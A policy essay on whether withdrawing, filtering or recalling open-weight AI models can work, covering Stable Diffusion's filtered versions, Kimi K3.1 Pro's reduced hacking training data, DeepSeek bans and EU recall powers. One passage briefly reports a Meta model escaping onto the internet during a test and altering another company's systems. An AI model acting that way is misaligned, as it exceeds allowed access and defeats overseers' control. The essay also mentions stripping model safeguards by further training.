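Altered models are harder to recognise than altered pictures. Perceptual hashing can recognise a cropped or lower-quality copy of a film because the copy must still look like the original for people to want to watch it. Any change to a model's weights changes its exact hash, so the altered copy no longer matches, and a model has no appearance for a perceptual hash to record.

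A hub could look for altered copies of a model by comparing weights, because further training often changes most of them only slightly. It could also give two models the same questions and compare their answers. Either check would take far more work than matching a short code. A determined uploader could disguise the model by training it further, and harmless models derived from the same original might look just as similar as harmful ones.

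Most people may not bother to alter a file so that its hash no longer matches. More than half of the images that companies reported to NCMEC were repeats, and the volunteers who saved Civitai's models apparently left the files unaltered. Once hubs began matching hashes, uploaders would probably adapt, as they did with the Christchurch video, and the hubs would have to keep adding altered versions to the list.

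The American reporting law suggests another weakness in relying on hubs to act when they learn of a problem, because a company that must respond only to what it knows has a reason not to look. The Canadian centre also found hosts again accepting pictures it had told them to remove. A rule for model hubs would work better if it required them to check new uploads against the list, as the British codes do for abuse images. Uploaders would also need a way to appeal, because a model is more likely than an abuse image to be listed by mistake.

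Developers can also check data for abuse images before training a model. In 2025 Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images it had detected in AI training data. The reports lacked the details NCMEC needed to find offenders or victims. But a developer who removes such images before training doesn't have to remove them from the finished model, which doesn't store them as separate files that anyone could match or delete.

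In the gun case, Davis's reply to the "too late" objection depended on the new files adding to the danger, because the milling instructions would have let people make a much more serious weapon than a single-shot plastic pistol. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to stop the release of a new model would need to show that the model adds a similarly large risk beyond that of the models already public.

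## Stable Diffusion: whether earlier releases make later safeguards pointless

A new model adds little danger if people can already do the same harm with an older one. In its strongest form, the "too late" objection is that one unsafe release therefore defeats every later rule, because anyone dissatisfied with a safer model can go back to the unsafe one. The image generator Stable Diffusion is a good test because its developer, Stability AI, released a barely filtered version in 2022, a filtered one three months later, and another in 2023 that it apparently did not filter.

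### How the versions differed

Stability AI released the weights of the first Stable Diffusion model in August 2022 and of several more 1.x versions by October. It trained them on pictures from LAION-5B, a huge index of online images and captions that included a lot of pornography and some child abuse images. The company added a classifier to block sexual pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights could disable it by changing one line of code. In September, researchers released DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an image generator what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. Users could then make sexual images of people they knew as well as of celebrities.

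Version 2.0 came out in November 2022. This time Stability AI used a detector made by LAION to remove sexual pictures from the training data, so the model hardly learned to draw them. A user who wants the missing ability cannot restore it by changing a line of code and has to train the model further, which takes suitable images, computing time and some skill.

Fortune (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made noticeably better pictures but that people found it harder to make images of celebrities or sexual content with it. Some users were angry. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a group that makes AI pornography, who objected that no one stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, answered that users could train the model on sexual images themselves. He also said no critic had explained why it made sense to publish a model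 containing both sexual content and images of children. A generator that has learned both can combine them, which is a good reason for the filter.

Stability AI loosened its filter within weeks. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes in version 2.1. The company still kept a filter, since the description of version 2.1 on Microsoft Azure mentions LAION's detector. Artnet News predicted that the restrictions in version 2 would "almost certainly be quickly undone" because anyone could alter the model.

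### The counts on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for "nsfw" (short for "not safe for work"), "nude" and "naked", and counted the results for each generation of Stable Diffusion. They also calculated the ratio of derivatives with a sexual-content tag to those without one. The last column of the table is calculated from these ratios.

| Version | Sexual content filtered from training data? | Results for the three searches | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Other derivatives |
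|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Hardly | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | about 76,000 |
| 2.x (2022) | Yes | 128 | 186 | about 930 |
| SDXL (2023) | Apparently not | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | about 28,000 |

Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. The "nsfw" search for 1.x reached that limit, and all three SDXL searches presumably did too, since their total is exactly 300,000. The figures therefore can't show how far SDXL is ahead of 1.x. Some pictures probably match more than one of the search words, so they are counted more than once and inflate the totals. Neither problem matters much for 2.x, which had 128 results in all.

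A more serious limit is that the searches found all kinds of sexual content, much of which involves no victim. Kamachee and colleagues use it as a stand-in for abuse because searching for abuse itself would raise ethical and legal problems, and they acknowledge that some sexual AI content is cartoons. They also counted video models in autumn 2025, after Civitai had banned models of real people. If they counted the Stable Diffusion derivatives at about the same time, the totals leave out the add-ons most clearly meant for abuse.

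### Why so few people made sexual images with version 2

The filter may have made version 2 so bad at sexual images that people could not easily use it for them. Or people who wanted such images may have kept using 1.x, which was free and already on their disks. Both explanations are probably true, but they affect the "too late" objection differently. Later safeguards would work well if only the filter mattered, but if people stayed with 1.x, the filter protected version 2's reputation and perhaps did not protect any people.

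Version 2 had about 1/200 as many sexual derivatives as 1.x, but also only about 1/80 as many other derivatives, so most of the difference comes from people not building on version 2. The ratio of sexual derivatives to others was 0.20 for version 2 and 0.49 for 1.x. The filter may therefore have reduced sexual uses by more than half relative to other uses, a much smaller effect than the search results suggest.

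The filter was also one reason for the model's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had "abandoned" version 2.0 because it could not make sexual content. Others complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles. Version 2 used a different text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's words, so some instructions may have stopped working. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design or taste may explain part of the result.

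Artnet's prediction was mostly wrong. Users could have trained sexual content back into version 2, as Mostaque had said, and a few did, but 186 derivatives in three years is a small number. It is hard to credit the filter for this, because 1.x was still available and could produce the same content with no extra effort.

Nobody has a count of abusive images before and after November 2022, which would be needed to tell how much abuse the filter prevented. Reports to NCMEC that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but they include other offences, such as guides to grooming children, and do not show which generator people used. Abuse kept growing after Stability AI filtered version 2, but it might have grown faster without the filter.

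### What happened when Stability AI apparently dropped the filter

Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023. Its technical report gave no details about sexual content in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used the model that the company had resumed including it. SDXL's ratio of sexual derivatives to other derivatives was 0.69, the highest of the three generations.

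SDXL is the best evidence against the idea that old models make new ones irrelevant. People who wanted sexual images already had 1.x and tens of thousands of its derivatives, yet many of them adopted SDXL, presumably because it made better pictures. If Stability AI had filtered SDXL as strictly as version 2.0, many of those users would probably have been limited to 2022 image quality, at least until another company published a better model.

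The sequence also shows how an early release can undermine a later safeguard without anybody breaking it. Users compared the filtered version 2 with the unfiltered 1.x and preferred 1.x. Stability AI then loosened the filter and apparently abandoned it. A company that filters voluntarily risks losing users to earlier models and to competitors. A law that applied to every developer would remove the risk from competitors, but users could still go back to earlier models.

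### Removing version 1.5

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's index contained links to child abuse images and that Stable Diffusion 1.5, by then the best known of the 1.x models, was the most popular model for making explicit pictures. LAION withdrew the index immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images.

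The New York company Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page on 29 August, the day before LAION's announcement. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer maintained. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, who later gave the Senate testimony about ponies and barns, had asked the company why the model was still public. The timing suggests that pressure played some part, but Runway did not say so.

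By 7 September a community account had put a copy on Hugging Face, described as a "legacy deprecated" model. The site listed 3.77 million downloads for that copy in April 2025. When a user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access to Runway's page that July, someone on the forum gave them the copy's address. At least two more copies were online in summer 2026, one on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* page, where it is labelled a mirror of the deprecated original.

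Hugging Face could easily have found these copies, because their uploaders said what they were. But Runway said it had removed its page because it no longer maintained the model, which gave Hugging Face no particular reason to remove other people's copies. If Runway had cited child safety and asked the site to block exact copies, the millions of people and programs that used the old address would at least not have had such a convenient replacement.

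The copies have become less important anyway. By November 2025 the downloads listed for the community copy on Hugging Face had fallen by 37%, to 2.36 million. Downloads of a companion model, which repaints part of an existing picture, had fallen by 86%, from 3.31 million to 476,000. Automatic programs account for some of these downloads, but a decline is what one would expect as newer generators do the same work better. The uploader of another copy calls the model "several major generational upgrades behind" on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page and keeps it as an archive.

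People can also improve an old model after its release, which slows this decline. DreamBooth made 1.x far more useful for abuse than it was when Stability AI released it, and the add-ons on Civitai made it more useful still. Someone who only wants a convincing still picture can probably keep using version 1.5 for years.

### Video models

Version 1.5 could not make realistic videos. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten families of open-weight video generators that had become popular by October 2025, and found that a few of them accounted for most of the sexual material. Among the models they found on Civitai and an archive of its content, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the sexual ones and 41% of the others. In sexual forums on Reddit, Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% of the results and Wan for 40%.

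These models added to what the public could already do. People can turn pictures from older image generators into short videos with extra tools, but this usually takes longer and gives worse results. The Internet Watch Foundation found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The increase is so large presumably because it had found very few in 2024, two years after the first Stable Diffusion. Safeguards on the first good video models could have kept such videos rare for longer.

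Wan also suggests that filtering may not achieve much. Alibaba's technical report says in one sentence that the company scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered it, and Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. The developers of CogVideoX also said they had filtered their data, but people seldom used that model for sexual videos. It accounted for 0.6% of the results in the sexual Reddit forums and 7.9% in the ordinary ones. A rule that only required developers to filter would treat the two models alike. To distinguish them, a rule would need to set a standard for the finished model and check that the model still meets it after some further training, because users will train it further. None of the ten developers reported testing for sexual content in that way.

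### The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument

Kamachee and colleagues call this objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. On this view, one company's precautions are worth little if another company doesn't take them, so safeguarding future models is pointless because Wan and Stable Video Diffusion already exist. They reject the argument for several reasons.

They argue that many of the people who make sexual images of others without consent are teenagers with little technical skill, and that a modest obstacle may stop them. They compare this with piracy, citing research which found that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Safeguards may also prevent accidental harm and keep abusive uses from coming to seem normal, and they make it easier to legally punish people who deliberately get round them. They also argue that the first widely used tools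 shape what later developers and users expect. For example, people trained many models on LAION's index before LAION cleaned it, and some of those models are still in common use. They conclude that calling later safeguards pointless because of earlier releases is a pretext for a "race to the bottom".

The point about skill is right but incomplete, because most teenagers use websites and apps that others have built on an open model rather than installing Wan themselves. The builders have the skill to choose an older, unfiltered generator and a financial reason to do so. A filter on a new model therefore affects these teenagers only indirectly, by keeping the apps they use from improving.

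Piracy is a better comparison for takedowns than for filtering. Removing links makes a pirated film harder to find, but filtering version 2 of Stable Diffusion left version 1.5 available. Filtering is more like Britain's 2012 block on The Pirate Bay, when users moved to other sites they already knew. To have a similar effect to the later, wider blocks, developers would have to filter new models while model hubs removed the old ones.

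LAION's history partly supports the objection, because choices made in 2022 were still causing harm years later, after LAION had corrected the mistake. But it is also a good reason to set rules before the next kind of model arrives, and the video models show what happens when that isn't done.

The reply therefore holds for abilities that public models do not yet have or have only in a poor form. It is weak where an old model is already good enough for what the abuser wants. Rules for open models would also not cover hosted services with poor safeguards. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour.

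### Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving out attack material

Developers of language models also filter training data, for example to try to limit what the models know about biological weapons. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works less well against simple tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Moonshot AI provided some evidence in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The model became better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and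 security exercises among the tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding work.

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to its hacking skills, to measure their effect. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Most of the scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score for GLM-5.3 comes from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

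| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, about a sixth. The test may understate their effect, because the uncut model was already close to the maximum score, and the share of tasks the model failed doubled. On ExploitGym, a harder test that separates models better, IT之家 reports that the released model solved 20.7% of tasks, compared with 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Still, anyone can now download a model that solves more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as the company's previous model.

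Moonshot's filtering had a much weaker effect than sexual-content filtering seems to have had on Stable Diffusion. One reason is that a model can draw landscapes without seeing pornography, but it can hardly become excellent at finding and fixing bugs without learning how code goes wrong. Another is that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already finished pretraining, the long first stage of training, and filtered only the later stages. Casper and colleagues say that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards.

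When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, The Decoder reported. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro refused no questions on safety grounds in tests by Artificial Analysis, which gave it the highest hacking score of any open-weight model. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking abilities but does not stop it while general coding skill keeps improving.

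The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot's stated rule was not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot applied the rule by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison was generous, and open models would have been more relevant, because the owners of closed models can still withdraw them. DeepSeek's open model was already ahead of the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may have achieved little.

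The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument thus applied to K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot announced it. The argument's strength depends largely on what DeepSeek does next. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was considering restricting some of its models' abilities, Colville reports.

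Other Chinese developers had begun to do so. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the export controls that China proposed in mid-October, but Moonshot announced its trimmed model only a week after the proposal, so it must have started the work earlier, perhaps expecting such rules. Alibaba instead released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

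## Government bans: DeepSeek and the EU's power to recall models

Governments acted against DeepSeek well before its models became a hacking concern. In early 2025, regulators in Italy and South Korea moved against the company's chatbot because of how it handled personal data. These measures, which many people called bans, covered only the service that DeepSeek ran, so anyone in either country could still download the open weights of its R1 model. The European Union now has a formally wider power. Since 2 August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model itself.

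### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, 13 days after they launched the app worldwide. The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to them.

The Garante disagreed. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. The Garante objected that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and that the companies had no representative in the EU. It also found that the app was no longer in the app stores, but that people who had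 already registered could still log in on the website.

A chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, so fully obeying another Italian authority's order not to handle Italians' data would have meant closing the service to Italy. That does not seem to have happened. A decision by Italy's competition authority on 16 December 2025, less than a year after that order, describes the website as accessible from Italy and records a reply the chatbot gave in Italian on 10 December (AGCM, 2025). The competition authority had been investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be wrong, and it accepted the company's offer to display permanent warnings in Italian.

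DeepSeek also promised to show its terms in Italian to visitors with Italian internet addresses. It could therefore tell roughly who was in Italy and could have blocked most of them.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek with a milder measure. It recommended that the company suspend the service while fixing its privacy problems, and DeepSeek agreed. The app left South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the commission only advised them to be careful, according to Fortune (2025).

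The commission published its findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without their consent. One of the Chinese companies, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had also received what people typed into the chatbot. The commission estimated that this affected about 1.5 million users. That figure may count regular users many times, because it equals the commission's estimate of about 50,000 daily users over one month, multiplied by 30 days.

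By then DeepSeek had stopped sending users' prompts to the ByteDance affiliate, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and begun checking ages. Downloads resumed on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* (2025) reports that the company had published a privacy policy in Korean but accepted only part of the commission's recommendations.

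The app was unavailable in app stores for ten weeks, and most existing users probably noticed nothing. The suspension worked because DeepSeek wanted new South Korean customers. It had told the commission that it considered the market important, whereas it told the Garante that it was not in the Italian market.

### Why the weights were not a loophole

Neither regulator tried to stop people from using R1's weights, and the harm they were addressing gave them no reason to. Someone in Milan who ran R1 on a home computer sent no data to China. An Italian company that ran it for customers would have handled their data itself and could not have claimed that data protection law didn't apply to it.

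While the DeepSeek app was still suspended, South Korea's privacy chief, Ko Hak-su, called the use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", though he wanted agencies to watch for security problems (Asia Business Daily, *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply with*, 2025).

In July 2025, the Czech government told ministries and the bodies under them to stop using DeepSeek's products on state-owned devices within 30 days. The country's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), issued a warning to operators of critical infrastructure at the same time. Both measures exempt DeepSeek's open-source language models if people run them locally with no means of contacting the company's servers. The exemption also requires public source code, so a strict official could question whether open-weight models qualify.

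Some objections to DeepSeek still apply when people run the model locally. In April 2025 a US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party accused the company of altering or suppressing up to 85% of responses to suit the party, presumably on politically sensitive subjects. The committee blamed automatic filters and biases built into the model. People who run the model elsewhere avoid any filter on DeepSeek's servers but still get the biases from training, which are in the weights.

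CEPS argues that enforcement against DeepSeek showed that requiring a foreign developer to appoint a European representative means little when the weights spread as copied files. The argument about files is right, but the Italian case is weak evidence for it, because the Garante never tried to control the files. DeepSeek's website, which one company controlled, stayed open despite the order.

### What the EU means by withdrawal and recall

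The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" and "recall" roughly as product safety law does. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure that aims to return a system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

The definitions leave three difficulties for anyone who wants to recall a model.

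- They cover only AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot. The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as R1, as a component that companies build into systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks the changes made in 2026, shows that legislators left both definitions limited to systems.
- A deployer is a person or body using a system under its own authority, but not someone using it for personal, non-professional activity. Recall as defined therefore has no clear application to hobbyists with a copy at home.
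- Both definitions turn on what a measure aims to do. A developer could plausibly satisfy them by making a serious effort, even if most copies survived.

Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the text on the Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Courts would probably apply the definitions of withdrawal and recall for AI systems to models by analogy, but no court has yet had to decide this, and the Commission does not appear to have recalled a model.

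### How the Commission would use the power

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. According to an article by EuroProspects, EU legislators centralised the work partly to avoid a problem with data protection law, under which companies can favour countries with lenient regulators.

1. A developer whose training run passes 10^25 arithmetic operations, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Act presumes that a model this large has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause harm on a large scale, though the developer can argue otherwise.
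2. The AI Office talks to the developer about how it is meeting its obligations. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice". It can also demand documents and access to the model for testing.
3. If talks are not enough, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. Before it does, the AI Office may open a formal dialogue, and the Commission can make any safety commitments that the developer offers binding.
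4. A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.
5. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act calls these demands "requests", but a company that refuses one can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with an annual turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half of it, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

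The June 2026 directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came with no hearing and no published standard. A developer in the same position would have more protection in the EU, though less than it might expect. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but under Article 93 a recall, which is more drastic, needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". Developers are guaranteed a hearing before a fine, but not before a recall request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

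### What a recall could require

**The owner of a hosted model** could comply with a recall order within hours. The Commission's power covers the EU market, so the owner could block connections from EU countries and keep serving everyone else. It would not have to establish users' nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do in June. Some people in the EU would still reach the model, by VPN or through software that an EU company runs on American servers.

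**The developer of an open-weight model** is also a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, and the exemptions for open-source developers do not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer could close its own service in the EU, delete its download pages, tell known customers to stop using the model, and publish a corrected version. It could do little about other people's copies. As with WizardLM-2, the licence may also give people a legal argument for keeping theirs. GLM-5.2, for example, was released under the permissive MIT License, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

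When someone uploads a model to a hub such as Hugging Face, the uploader, not the hub, is the provider under the Commission's guidelines (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make a hub delete a mirror. The hub is not clearly a distributor either, since the Act defines distributors as companies that supply AI systems rather than models. The Commission might find an argument in the EU's rules for online platforms, or it could ask the hub to remove the model. A large company would probably agree if the model's own developer had recalled it, but an uncooperative hub would have a good case for refusing.

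The guidelines also leave out most people who alter models. They become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A good data-centre GPU performs perhaps 5 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would take about 11 weeks. Removing a model's safeguards or training an add-on for it takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

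| Who has the model | Can the Commission use Article 93? | What would survive a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a hosted model | Yes | The weights, and the service outside the EU |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Yes | Downloaded copies, mirrors and derivatives |
| Hub hosting other people's models | No | Whatever the hub chooses to keep |
| Company building open weights into a product | Usually no | Its product, unless another law applies |
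| Maker of a derivative | Almost never | The derivative |

The fourth row has one important exception. If a developer expressly excludes the EU when it releases a model, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. The Commission could then act against that company, even if the developer were in Hangzhou and had never responded to the Commission.

Timing also limits this power. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so DeepSeek does not yet have to make the original R1 comply. Few people will care about R1 by then. The duty to notify the Commission about large training runs may be more useful, because officials can learn of a model before anyone has a copy. But it covers only developers that intend to supply the EU, and a developer with no business there has little to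 lose by ignoring it.

### The nudification ban

In 2026, EU legislators amended the AI Act to ban apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, as well as the use of AI to make child abuse images. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

Authorities can enforce it without a model recall. They can act against an app because of what it does, and don't need to find out which image generator it uses or how many other copies of that generator exist. The app is still illegal if the operator replaces the generator with an altered version. This approach suits image models because they soon reappear after a takedown, as Civitai's did.

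The ban will work best on businesses that advertise, take payments or depend on app stores, and less well on anonymous sites outside Europe. It probably does not cover a teenager who uses software on a home computer to make a fake nude of a classmate, because the Act's duties for deployers exclude personal use. Ordinary criminal law has to deal with that. General image editors are the hardest case, because nobody sells them for this purpose but many will make such images on request. How strictly regulators treat editors without adequate safeguards may matter more than how many dedicated apps they shut down.

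### Rules that leave existing copies alone

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that companies would need permission to export. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect GLM-5.3 and R1.

The draft would also control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US directive of June did almost the reverse, by treating a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, since a company can later end access to a hosted model but not to a downloaded one.

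An exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. The ministry has partly dealt with this by requiring companies, until then, to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

In the United States, the concern is that some companies already depend on Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the American companies using them. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

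They used "removal" to mean replacing the models inside products, which is a different task from destroying files. One company can do this fairly quickly. Straight Arrow News reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek within a few months in 2026 to save money. Replacing models across the economy would take longer, partly because nobody has a list of who uses what, and US law does not require companies to disclose who built the model behind a product. There can also be several companies between a model and its users. Airbnb, for example, has said that it uses Chinese models only to a limited extent and through approved American vendors.

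Price will also discourage companies from switching voluntarily, since Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less to run than American ones, according to Straight Arrow News. A condition in federal contracts gives companies a financial reason to switch, and the government can enforce it by refusing to pay. Like the Czech rule, the condition doesn't remove any copies of the weights. It also does nothing about criminals who use the same model, so it addresses worries about dependence and espionage better than worries about misuse.

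### Whether governments should block open releases

If governments can do so little about published weights, the obvious alternative is to stop some models from being published. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, argues in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* that this should happen very rarely. He accepts the main argument for it, that an open release is "effectively irreversible". But he would require clear evidence on two points before a government blocked one:

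- releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use;
- blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and would not just move access to another country or another site.

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would.

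For measures short of a block, Buytaert wants each party to be responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, hubs for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it, product builders for what their systems may do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He once favoured something like the approval process for medicines, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving, with safety standards for cars, tests for drivers and licences that bars can lose.

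His experience with Drupal supports part of this. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private until it has a fix, then tells every site owner to upgrade. But site owners upgrade because the flaw endangers them. With an AI model, the correction matters most for people who misuse it, and they are the least likely to install it because they may want to keep the old version, which lacks the new safeguards.

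Mark MacCarthy argues for reviewing open-weight models before release on the same terms as closed ones. He agrees that banning open models in general is a "terrible idea", but objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave open models out. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy finds it absurd that this should excuse Meta from tests it would otherwise face.

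Testing an open model is useful even though anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards, because testers can examine the model with its safeguards removed and judge the release by what they find. MacCarthy responds to the common objection that such testing is pointless by arguing that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by distilling or fine-tuning them. That is a weaker answer, since the owner of a closed model can close the account of a customer who does it.

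Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a release is safe enough. They say that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can take the model back. They also object to leaving the decision to individual companies. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 model as possibly able to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Nobody outside DeepSeek had to find out whether R1 was equally dangerous before its weights were public. The comparison does not show that it was, because general tests do not measure knowledge of weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge.

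Buytaert and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because he also wants developers to test their models. They differ over models whose dangers remain uncertain after testing, which Buytaert would let developers publish and Özcan and colleagues would not. His standard would probably have allowed the release of GLM-5.3, since its hacking ability was serious but not obviously a route to mass casualties. It would not have stopped Stable Diffusion 1.5 either, because it ignores abuse, and sexual abuse is the best-documented harm that open-weight models have caused.

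Reviews can also harm developers. Defense Distributed waited two years for the State Department to rule on most of its gun files, and most AI models would no longer be commercially viable after a delay that long. A short deadline would avoid much of this harm. Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing, so a developer can evidently tolerate a review of about that length.
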